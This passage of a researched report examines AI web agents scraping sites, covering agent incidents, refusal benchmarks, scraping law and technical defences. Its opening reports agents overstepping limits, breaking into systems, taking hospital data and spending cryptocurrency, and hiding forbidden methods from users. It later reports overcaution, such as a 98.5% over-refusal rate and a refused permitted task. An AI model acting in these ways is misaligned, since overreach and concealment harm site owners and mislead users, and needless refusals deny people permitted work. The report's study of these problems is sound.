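The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cyber security challenge. According to Scientific American, the institute also saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours". *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. METR collects notable incidents, so this isn't an estimate of how common deception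 is. Novices would find it hard to notice that an agent was using a forbidden method if the agent was also hiding it.

Misunderstanding the rules explains the intrusions less well than it explains the ScrapeBench results. One agent attacking Hugging Face wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" but continued. The model that took the hospital data repeatedly questioned whether this was "ethical", and the one that spent the cryptocurrency reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A model's written reasoning may not fully reflect why it acts, but these passages suggest that clearer rules alone would not have stopped the agents.

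Companies can't simply train persistence away, because users want it. Axios points out that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before it made a major advance on a mathematical problem that had been open for 167 years. A novice likewise wants an agent to try again when a page doesn't load. The difficulty is teaching the agent to tell an error it should work around from a block it should respect.

OpenAI has tightened its security, grading and monitoring, and has cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation. Cutting off access can prevent accidents in testing, but a web agent needs the internet to be useful to customers.

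### What refusals achieve

An agent that refuses a request can protect a site but may also block legitimate work. ScrapeBench's abstract highlights a 98.5% over-refusal rate for Claude, but that figure comes only from the prompt that told Claude to ignore the rules. With that prompt, Claude refused nearly everything, whether or not the site forbade scraping. Imperial and colleagues suggest that the wording may have triggered Claude's safety mechanisms.

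Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Kimi all declined more forbidden sites when the user told them to ignore the rules than when the user didn't mention rules. A novice who has never heard of terms of service would therefore get more pages from these models than one who knows about them and tells the agent to ignore them.

An agent can also decline to scrape because it lacks information. In one example run, Claude declined to scrape the site of the car rental company Budget because it could not read the terms, which needed a browser to display. The site's robots.txt allowed scraping, and the researchers had found no ban. A user would have had to find and check the terms or give up on a permitted task.

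Models that refuse too readily could also hinder defenders. A company investigating a break-in might ask a model to analyse material that looks much like an attack, and the model might refuse.

Refusals protect a site less when users can easily try another model. In the adversarial condition, Claude left 99.7% of the forbidden sites alone, while Grok left only 0.6% alone. Some novices would give up after Claude refused, in the same way that many booter customers apparently failed to follow their supplier to a new address, but anyone willing to try a second model could usually get the page.

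## What the law deters

A user who switches to another model to get a forbidden page may still have breached the site's contract or, in some circumstances, broken a law. Better software does not weaken legal rules the way it weakens a CAPTCHA. But legal rules deter only people who think the site's owner could identify them and would sue.

### Access "without authorization"

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984 to stop computer hacking. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. It now covers practically any computer connected to the internet. The victim can also sue, but only if the violation caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

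The Act doesn't define "without authorization", and scraping cases have mostly depended on what a site's owner must do to withhold authorization. In EF's case against Zefer, the firm that built Explorica's scraper, a federal appeals court wrote in 2003 that a public website could ban scrapers by saying so on its pages. On that view, most of the popular sites in ScrapeBench could invoke hacking law against anyone who scraped them. Later courts required more than a posted rule.

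*Facebook v. Power Ventures* concerned a company that accessed Facebook accounts with their users' permission. In 2008 Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It then offered users rewards for recruiting friends and caused Facebook to send those friends invitations. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

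In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled that Power began violating the CFAA only after it received the letter. Until then, it could reasonably have thought its users' permission was enough. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users shared their passwords voluntarily. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but still needs the bank's permission to enter the bank. They added that breaching a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The trial court later awarded Facebook about $79,600.

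*Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police officer's misuse of a database, not scraping. The officer, a sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate, though he was allowed to use the database only for police work. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does that by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by using permitted ones for a bad reason. The Court described this as a question of whether the gates are up or down. It reasoned that the government's broader reading would make millions of people criminals for breaking rules about computer use, such as employees who send personal emails from work. In a footnote, it left open whether a gate has to be technical or could be a written policy.

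In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit applied the idea of gates to public web pages. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop and tried to block it, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The court sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after *Van Buren*. It reasoned that anyone could view the profiles without logging in, so there was no gate, and a letter could not create one. Because the ruling was on a temporary order, the court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied, but later courts have treated the decision as the rule for public data.

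hiQ still lost the case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that in November 2022 the trial court found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. A month later hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. The contract claim succeeded where the hacking claim had failed because hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's terms.

In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled in *Meta v. Bright Data* that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public data without logging in. Bright Data, which sells datasets and scraping tools, had Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta argued that by opening them the company had promised not to scrape. The judge found that the terms governed what people did as users of Meta's services. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped data from behind a login, and Meta dropped the case the following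 month. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so another site could try broader ones.

A hobbyist in California who copies 500 public catalogue pages without an account therefore faces little risk under the CFAA. Courts outside the western states don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but the $5,000 threshold applies everywhere, and even large companies can struggle to meet it. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by having others collect fares from Ryanair's site, and it put the airline's loss at $5,000. The judge threw out the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved it lost that much.

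### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet works inside the user's own Amazon account, so *hiQ*'s rule about public pages did not settle whether Amazon could keep it out. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in August 2025, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter on October 31 and sued within days. In the letter, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had earlier run agents through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, and had agreed to stop.

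Much of the dispute was about disclosure. Amazon wanted Comet's user-agent line to show that an agent was at work, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity declined. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the line after Amazon first identified and blocked the agent.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Her reasoning followed *Power Ventures*. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that customers' permission made no difference. She had earlier called the decision close. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents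 from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy data it had obtained there. The order never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

On August 4, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The opinion concentrates on who "accesses" the website, a question the court had skipped in *Power Ventures*.

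The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read to mean a person or a company. They held that Comet's agent is "a tool, not a person", so someone else must be accessing Amazon's computers. *Van Buren* had defined access as entering a computer system. When a customer gives the agent a task, it sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. Only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer enters Amazon's computers with the agent's help, and that Perplexity probably does not.

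The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

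Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon had argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges found this harm too abstract. Amazon had also argued that the agent posed security risks, but Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Amazon also had a commercial reason to object. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says that Amazon designs its store to get people to buy more than they came for, which doesn't work on an agent that buys only the toilet paper it was sent to buy.

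The ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. It treats Perplexity as not having accessed Amazon's store because its messages pass through the customer's laptop, even though Perplexity's servers work out each step and the customer may not be watching. A cloud agent could do the same shopping from its developer's server, and Ropes & Gray warn that the result might then be different. Amazon's staff would see little difference between the two visits. The distinction gives developers a test they can apply in advance, which matters for a criminal law, but it also gives them an incentive to route visits through their customers' machines.

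The judges limited the decision to the facts before them. They did not decide whether a company might control an agent closely enough to count as the one accessing the site, or whether a customer can authorise an agent to access a site whose owner objects. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court asked who accessed Amazon rather than whether Perplexity had permission, so *Power Ventures* remains good law.

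Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the panel had failed to follow precedent and that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026). It also asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

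The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The appeal depended on which computers contact Amazon's, so evidence on that point could reopen the CFAA claim. The trial court had apparently not ruled on the new complaint by early December.

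### How the risk may move to the user

If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be legally responsible for that access. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could now sue them. The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service "for its users".

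A criminal case against an ordinary shopper seems very unlikely. The shopper has a valid password and looks only at their own account, so their access is authorized under *Van Buren*, and the Ninth Circuit said it did not want to turn such people into criminals. An agent that gains access its user did not have is a harder case. The CFAA requires intent, and a person who asked for a gym booking didn't intend to exploit a security flaw. Techdirt reports a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have violated the CFAA when their models broke into other companies' systems, partly because no human decided to do it. The same reasoning would apply to most novices, at least the first time.

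Breach of contract is a more realistic risk, because a person can agree to terms without reading them. Someone who ticks a box to accept terms when opening an account is normally bound by them. A visitor without an account is less likely to be bound. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that a site had linked to from the bottom of its pages, because nothing showed that the customer had noticed them. A novice who copies a public catalogue without an account may therefore have no contract with the site, but could be in breach if they copy it through an account.

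On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. A user who sees this message can no longer claim not to know the rule. In *Power Ventures*, a similar notice separated an innocent mistake from a violation. Amazon could argue that a customer who gets around the block after seeing the popup has also committed a violation. This argument is weaker against a customer than it was against Power, because Amazon still wants the customer to shop there and objects only to the software.

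Even a clear breach of contract may bring only small damages, because they normally cover only the loss it caused. Some companies set an amount in advance. Since 2024, X, formerly Twitter, has claimed $15,000 for each million posts that someone views or collects beyond its limit of a million a day. Someone who copied 500 posts would owe nothing under this rule, and would owe only $7.50 if the same rate applied from the first post.

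The music industry also moved from suing services to suing their users. It sued the file-sharing service Napster and won in 2001. Later services such as Grokster kept no central index of files, and in April 2003 a trial judge ruled that they were not liable for what their users copied. That September the record companies began suing users, and they had pursued more than 30,000 people when they ended the campaign in 2008. Many of the defendants had installed a free program and knew little about copyright. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that Grokster could be liable because it had encouraged infringement, but the lawsuits against users continued. However, the record companies could claim at least $750 per song under copyright law, and Amazon has no comparable incentive to sue its own customers.

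Courts may also find other ways to hold the makers of agents liable. Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* from 2007, in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and seems to have helped them avoid blocks. He expects judges to look more closely at how much help an agent's maker provides, with inconsistent results and high defence costs.

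### Copyright law and technical locks

Website owners have also tried using Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which was written for DVDs and other digital copies. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. For a company that wants to stop scrapers, its advantages over the CFAA are that it has no $5,000 threshold and that a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of bypassing without proof of loss.

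If each page counted as a separate act, the hobbyist would owe at least $100,000 for 500 pages, and the firm would owe at least $1 billion for 5 million. A judge may reduce the award if the defendant had no reason to know they were breaking the law. This would help a novice whose agent ticked a box on its own, but not a company that sells access to blocked pages.

Google sued SerpApi in December 2025. SerpApi sells Google's search results in a form that software can read. Google accused it of getting around SearchGuard, a system Google had introduced that year to block automated access to its results. A judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 but allowed Google to file a new version.

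Section 1201 fits bot checks awkwardly. It protects measures that control access to a work with the copyright owner's authority, but most of the content in Google's search results does not belong to Google. Google also shows the same results free to any visitor who appears human, so a judge has to decide whether its SearchGuard system controls access to a work or only how people reach it. If bot checks count as access controls, section 1201 would become a powerful legal tool against scraping on most sites that use them.

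Reddit's case is further from the ordinary idea of a lock, because the lock belongs to Google and protects posts whose copyright mostly belongs to Reddit's users. In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, two other data companies and Perplexity in New York, alleging that they had collected Reddit posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit. As a trap, Reddit created a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and it says the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Reddit's separate suit against Anthropic, filed in June 2025, relies mainly on contract. As of December 2026, neither Google nor Reddit appears to have won a final judgment on the section 1201 theory.

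A posted request not to scrape, such as a robots.txt file, probably does not count as an access control under section 1201. In late 2025 a New York judge rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI had violated the section by ignoring robots.txt, because the file doesn't control access to anything.

### A bill against disguised bots

Congress could instead regulate automated visitors that hide what they are. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915), a House bill, would do this, but it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

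A duty to disclose would address the central complaint in Amazon's case and let each site decide whether to admit an agent that identifies itself. It would also make signed agent identity more useful, because an unsigned agent would be breaking the law as well as a convention.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to the bill. It supported Perplexity in the Ninth Circuit, and the court used its account of how Comet works in its reasoning. The EFF complains that large companies have too often used the CFAA to bully newcomers that offer people helpful tools. A company that can recognise every rival's agent can also block it, and Amazon has shopping agents of its own.

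Any such law would also have to define disguise. Techdirt points out that browsers, privacy tools and testing software leave out identifying information every day. A broad definition could cover someone who is only trying to avoid advertisers, or a novice who turns on an agent's stealth mode.

### European rules

European law protects some collections of facts that American copyright law does not. Under the EU's 1996 Database Directive, a company that invested substantially in gathering, checking or presenting data can forbid others to extract a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years and applies even without a login or other technical barrier.

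This test considers the share of the database taken, not only the number of pages. The hobbyist's 500 entries would be a trivial part of a large retailer's catalogue but most of a small shop's. However, the EU's highest court ruled in 2004 that investment in creating data does not count, so a shop that merely lists its own prices may have no database right. In a 2021 case about a search engine that indexed a Latvian site's job advertisements, the same court added that extraction infringes the right only if it threatens the database owner's chance to recover its investment.

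A site without a database right can still restrict scraping by contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the court held that an airline could use its terms to forbid a price-comparison site from scraping fares, even if the EU Database Directive did not protect them. Such an airline can restrict its visitors more freely than one with a protected database, because the directive gives lawful users of a protected database certain rights that no contract can remove.

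The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives posted rules more legal force than they have in the United States. It allows people to copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners can reserve the right for online material in machine-readable form, so a line in a public file may determine whether the copying is legal.

Data protection law applies to information about people, even if they have made it public. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who collects such information needs a legal ground and normally has to tell the people concerned. In December 2024, France's regulator, the CNIL, fined Kaspr €240,000. Kaspr sold a browser extension that showed customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited, and had built a database of about 160 million contacts. The CNIL found, among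 other violations, that Kaspr had collected contact details that people had chosen to show only to their LinkedIn connections.

Using Kaspr took no more skill than using a web agent, and the regulator pursued the company. The fine was about 0.15 cents per contact, so the order to change its practices probably mattered more. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which would cover saving a few friends' addresses. A freelancer who asks an agent for a list of 500 sales leads is unlikely to know that the exemption does not apply.

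### Whom the rules deterred

The defendants in these cases look very different from most people who scrape. Most are companies that sell data, tools or access, such as Power, hiQ, Bright Data, SerpApi and Kaspr, and the same is true of the defendants in the fake-account cases that Meta and LinkedIn brought. Reported scraping lawsuits involve only a tiny fraction of the people who run bots.

Individuals have faced lawsuits and charges too, mostly after taking large amounts of data. In 2022 Meta sued a man in Turkey, accusing him of scraping more than 350,000 Instagram profiles. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, a skilled programmer, with downloading millions of academic articles from the library JSTOR through MIT's network. He died in 2013, before the trial. Of these individuals, the teenager in Nova Scotia comes closest to being a novice, and police dropped his case within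 a month.

Court records are a biased source on deterrence because they list the people whom the law failed to deter. Some people have certainly given up projects for fear of a lawsuit, but they don't appear in these records. The EFF says the risk of a CFAA claim comes up often when it advises developers, including those who only build tools for others. The paid participants in ScrapeBench also pressed the scraping button less often after a legal warning. Both groups had someone to tell them about the law, but a novice with an agent usually hears about it only if the agent or the website mentions it.

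Even a small risk of being sued would be enough to deter the hobbyist with an agent in the cost model, who spends $30 to get data worth $100, for a gain of $70. If being sued would cost them $50,000, a one in 700 chance of it would outweigh that gain. A shop could create that risk for 10,000 hobbyists by suing about 14 of them, provided the others heard about it. But it would first have to identify the scrapers among its customers, and 14 lawsuits could easily cost it more than the data was worth.

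Damages have less effect on the firm in the example. It expects $1 million from the data, so it would go ahead even if it were certain to pay the $500,000 that hiQ owed. An injunction is a greater threat because it would end the business, and a company with an office and customers cannot easily ignore one. Proxycurl closed within six months after LinkedIn sued it.

The law has therefore affected novices mainly through lawsuits against their suppliers. Meta sued the company behind Octoparse to stop thousands of customers whom it would never have sued one by one. An injunction against Perplexity would likewise have removed its agent from Amazon for every Comet user at once. The Ninth Circuit has made it harder to use hacking law this way against a supplier whose agent runs on its customers' own computers.

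## Identity, payment and closure: defences that do not rely on skill

Website operators who can't count on a court to keep agents out need defences that would still work if every visitor could program. They can ask software to prove who sent it by signing its requests, charge for each page, make the visitor's computer do a computation before it gets the page, or put pages behind a login. A language model that writes scrapers doesn't directly weaken any of these. But software that neither signs its requests nor pays may look like an ordinary reader, so operators often still need bot detection.

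### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself with a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake than a name in the user-agent line. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. A signed visit works like this:

1. The agent's operator generates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers the name of the site, an expiry time and the address of the public key.
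3. The agent sends the signature along with the request.
4. The site, or its anti-bot service, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.
5. The site decides how to treat the visitor.

AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* describes three policies for sites. A site can block all automated visitors, signed or not, admit any agent with a valid signature, or set terms for a particular agent, such as 100 requests a minute and no new accounts.

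A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed the request. The online marketplace that attackers visited under a popular agent's name could have refused all unsigned visits under that name if the real agent had signed every request. One small weakness is that anyone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it on the same site until it expires. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours.

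The signature does not prove that the agent behaves well or that its user is entitled to the page. Meunier and Major also note that an operator can abandon its address and set up another. This makes a list of banned agents easy to escape, so signatures are more useful to a site that lists the agents it admits.

The system also reveals nothing about agents that don't sign their requests. Meunier and Major write that a site receiving an unsigned request has "learned nothing about the sender", who may be a person or a bot.

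### Who signs, and why others might not

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set April 2026 as the date for sending the main specifications to final review. The group adopted its first draft only on September 1, so the standard is well behind schedule. The group's remit excludes judging agents' reputations, authenticating their users and telling unsigned bots from people.

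Companies have begun using Web Bot Auth before its final version. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare checks signatures across its network and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some requests and calls its system experimental. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around October 12, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). A DataDome researcher who noticed the change said so few requests were signed that sites still needed fingerprinting as well.

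Whether more agents sign will depend on how sites treat those that do. AWS promotes signing as a way to meet fewer CAPTCHAs, because many sites admit verified agents by default. Amazon's shop gives agents a reason not to sign. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself so that the shop could block it, and an agent that can pass for its user loses access to such a shop by signing.

That mostly concerns local agents. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and businesses to check signatures where they exist, and to protect important actions with spending caps and fresh confirmations, whoever appears to be acting. These protections can stop an unwanted payment, but they would do little to stop someone copying 500 prices.

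As Cloudflare explains in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), signatures also identify the agent's operator, not the person using it. If one user of a popular agent misbehaves, a site may have to tolerate it or block everyone who uses that agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a remedy called a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A shop could then set a separate limit for each user instead of one shared limit, though the many small scrapers in the earlier example would still stay under their individual limits.

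### Charging for pages

Once a site can identify a crawler, it can charge it. *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system that Cloudflare began testing privately on July 1, 2025. A site's owner sets one price per request for the whole site and chooses whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. A crawler that is required to pay but hasn't offered to receives the rarely used error code 402, "Payment Required", with the price. It can then repeat the request and agree to pay. It can also state the most it will pay in advance, in which case it pays only what the site charges. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site's owner.

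Only crawlers that have registered with Cloudflare and sign their requests can pay this way, so charging any other crawler effectively blocks it. Cloudflare also has to recognise a visitor as a crawler before it can send the 402 reply, so a local agent that looks like a person would read the page without paying.

Publishers that joined the programme include *Time*, *The Atlantic* and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, according to Search Engine Land's *Generative Engine Optimization (GEO)*. It is less clear whether crawler operators are willing to pay. Cloudflare counted more than a billion 402 replies a day from sites on its network, but conceded that crawlers too often ignored them, partly because no standard specified how to respond.

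Cloudflare has since announced a broader service, which lets customers charge for any page or dataset and receive payment in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Its payment protocol, x402, could let software pay without registering first. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, reported that the service was still in a closed test in October. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a separate scheme in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content and Cloudflare bills them for it, so the scheme relies on those companies to report honestly.

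In the cost model, charging everyone the same price per page can exclude small users without stopping a large, well-funded scraper. Suppose a site charges 15 cents a page. The hobbyist with an agent would have to pay $75 on top of the $30 the job already costs, and would give up because the data is worth only $100 to them. The firm would pay $750,000 for 5 million pages, but if AI wrote its scraper, it would still make $238,000 from data worth $1 million.

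Paying also has to be cheaper for the firm than evading the charge. Suppose the site charges one cent a page, and getting past its defences would cost half a cent. Over five million pages, paying would cost the firm $25,000 more. A 5% chance of a $500,000 judgment, like the one hiQ accepted, would make the expected costs equal. So the charge depends on bot detection and the law to make evasion expensive.

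Large AI companies more often negotiate a licence. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They work for Cloudflare, which hopes to profit from this market, but they concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers have lost.

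AI companies may also pay for things that are hard to get by scraping. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages change. Such hints can save a crawler from repeatedly fetching a page to check for changes, which also reduces the load on the site. They are worth much less to a novice who wants to copy a catalogue once.

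### Computing time as a price

Proof of work requires visitors to spend computing time rather than money, so it needs no billing system. Computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992 to deter junk email by requiring a computation for each message.

Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025, applies proof of work to websites. It sends the visitor's browser a piece of text, and the browser must find a number that, combined with the text, produces a checksum beginning with a certain number of zeros. The browser can only find it by guessing, which takes about 65,536 attempts on average for four zeros, but the site can check the answer with one calculation.

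Suppose a site requires one second of computing for every page, and a rented processor costs 3 cents an hour. A reader who opens 30 pages a day waits 30 seconds in total, or about three hours a year. A crawler that fetches a million pages needs 278 hours of processor time, which costs $8.33. With 100 processors, it finishes in less than three hours.

If a reader's time is worth $15 an hour, each page costs the reader 500 times as much as it costs the crawler. Adding one cent a page to the crawler's bill would require a 20-minute calculation, and no reader would wait that long. Proof of work therefore adds very little to the costs of anyone who can rent computers.

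Anubis requires even less than this, because a browser that passes the test can normally browse the site for a week without repeating it. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, estimated in August 2025 that one modest computer would need about six minutes to do the calculations for all 11,508 sites then known to use Anubis.

Email provides a precedent. In 2004 Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how proof of work would affect spammers, who could run it on other people's hijacked computers. They concluded that a calculation long enough to stop spam would also stop many legitimate senders.

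Anubis has nevertheless helped some sites, probably because many crawlers, like the command-line tools in the honeysite study, can't run the calculation. Their operators can get past Anubis by switching to software that includes a browser. Fayolle and colleagues note that Anubis's documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

### Decoy pages

Some operators try to waste a scraper's resources by feeding it worthless pages. Cloudflare introduced a free tool for this, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. When Cloudflare detects an unwanted crawler, the site shows it links that ordinary readers can't see. These lead to pages of AI-generated text, which link to more such pages. The text is unrelated to the site but factual, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. A visitor that follows several of these links is almost certainly a bot, so Cloudflare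 also uses these visits to improve its detection.

Decoys waste more of a crawler's time the more links it follows. A crawler that explores every link could spend hours on decoy pages, while a hobbyist's agent that opens 500 known product pages might never reach one. If it did, its user might not notice that some rows in their spreadsheet came from decoys, since nothing would look like an error.

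There is little public evidence of how well decoys work. Fayolle and colleagues did not test AI Labyrinth because it aims to delay bots rather than block them. A site that uses decoys must also pay to serve the extra pages, unless a company like Cloudflare does so on its behalf.

### How much of the web has closed

The best-known measurement comes from *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which audited 14,000 web domains that supply text for training AI models. It found that in a single year between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions had come to fully cover at least 5% of C4, a large public collection of web text, and at least 28% of its most important and best-maintained sources. When bans in terms of service were also counted, 45% of C4 was restricted.

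News sites were especially quick to block OpenAI's crawlers. The Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking them by the end of 2023, months after OpenAI published instructions for doing so.

Both studies mainly measure requests to stay away, which a scraper can ignore. Technical barriers seem to have spread more slowly. In the survey that Jeđud cites, the share of desktop sites with a bot protection service rose by only four percentage points in two years. Most of the popular sites that DataDome tested in 2026 still admitted all its test bots. No published study seems to have used one method to track how many pages block automated visitors over the whole period since 2023.

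Cloudflare's default settings could change that quickly, because so many sites use its network. Since July 2025, the company has blocked training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chooses otherwise. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare would extend default blocking to pages with advertising from September 15, 2026. These defaults apply to training crawlers, so they don't necessarily affect a person's agent.

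Some large platforms have closed more completely. Twitter put its posts behind a login in 2023. That July, Reddit began charging high-volume users of its official data interface 24 cents per 1,000 requests. At that price, 500 requests would cost a hobbyist 12 cents. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, calculated that its 7 billion requests a month would cost about $20 million a year, and shut the app down. The charge by volume did fall on the largest user, but that user was an app serving ordinary readers.

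### The case for closing, and who pays for it

Bots can be expensive for a website to serve. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had risen 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic but only 35% of page views, because they often request obscure pages that Wikimedia has to fetch from its central servers.

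Publishers also lose readers when AI products answer questions using their work. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories, but they don't establish how much of the fall AI caused. In Stack Overflow's *Beyond block or allow* (2026), an engineer at the company says crawlers that imitate people also use up advertising views, so advertisers pay to show adverts to software.

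The EFF accepts that bots can overload sites and that publishers have reason to worry about their income. But it objects, in an article Techdirt republished as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (2026), that reliable identification would let sites refuse anyone not on an approved list, which could exclude competitors, dissidents and people who can't afford to pay. Some of this has already begun, since many sites admit verified agents by default and still challenge others. Publishers can reply that they have no duty to serve every bot, and that charging bots for access is more generous than blocking them.

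Identification is also a poor substitute for a limit on traffic. In *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots*, Bailey and Vartanian (2026) argue against bills such as H.R. 9915, which would require bots to identify themselves, because a company could give its name and still request a site's pages 10,000 times a minute. The EFF's Daly and Noble (2026) also oppose the Senate version in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*.

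Archives have already lost access. Bailey works at the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine has preserved more than a trillion web pages. In August 2025 Reddit said it would let the Archive save little more than Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archived copies. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, found in January 2026 that 241 news sites in nine countries had asked the Archive not to use at least one of its crawlers on their pages. If other sites follow, future readers will lose part of the historical record because of how AI companies used the archived copies.

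Researchers have lost access mainly because of price. After Twitter ended free use of its data interface in 2023, Reuters reported on a survey in which researchers described more than 100 projects they had cancelled, suspended or changed. The top tiers of paid access started at about $42,000 a month, which few university departments could afford, though an AI company easily could.

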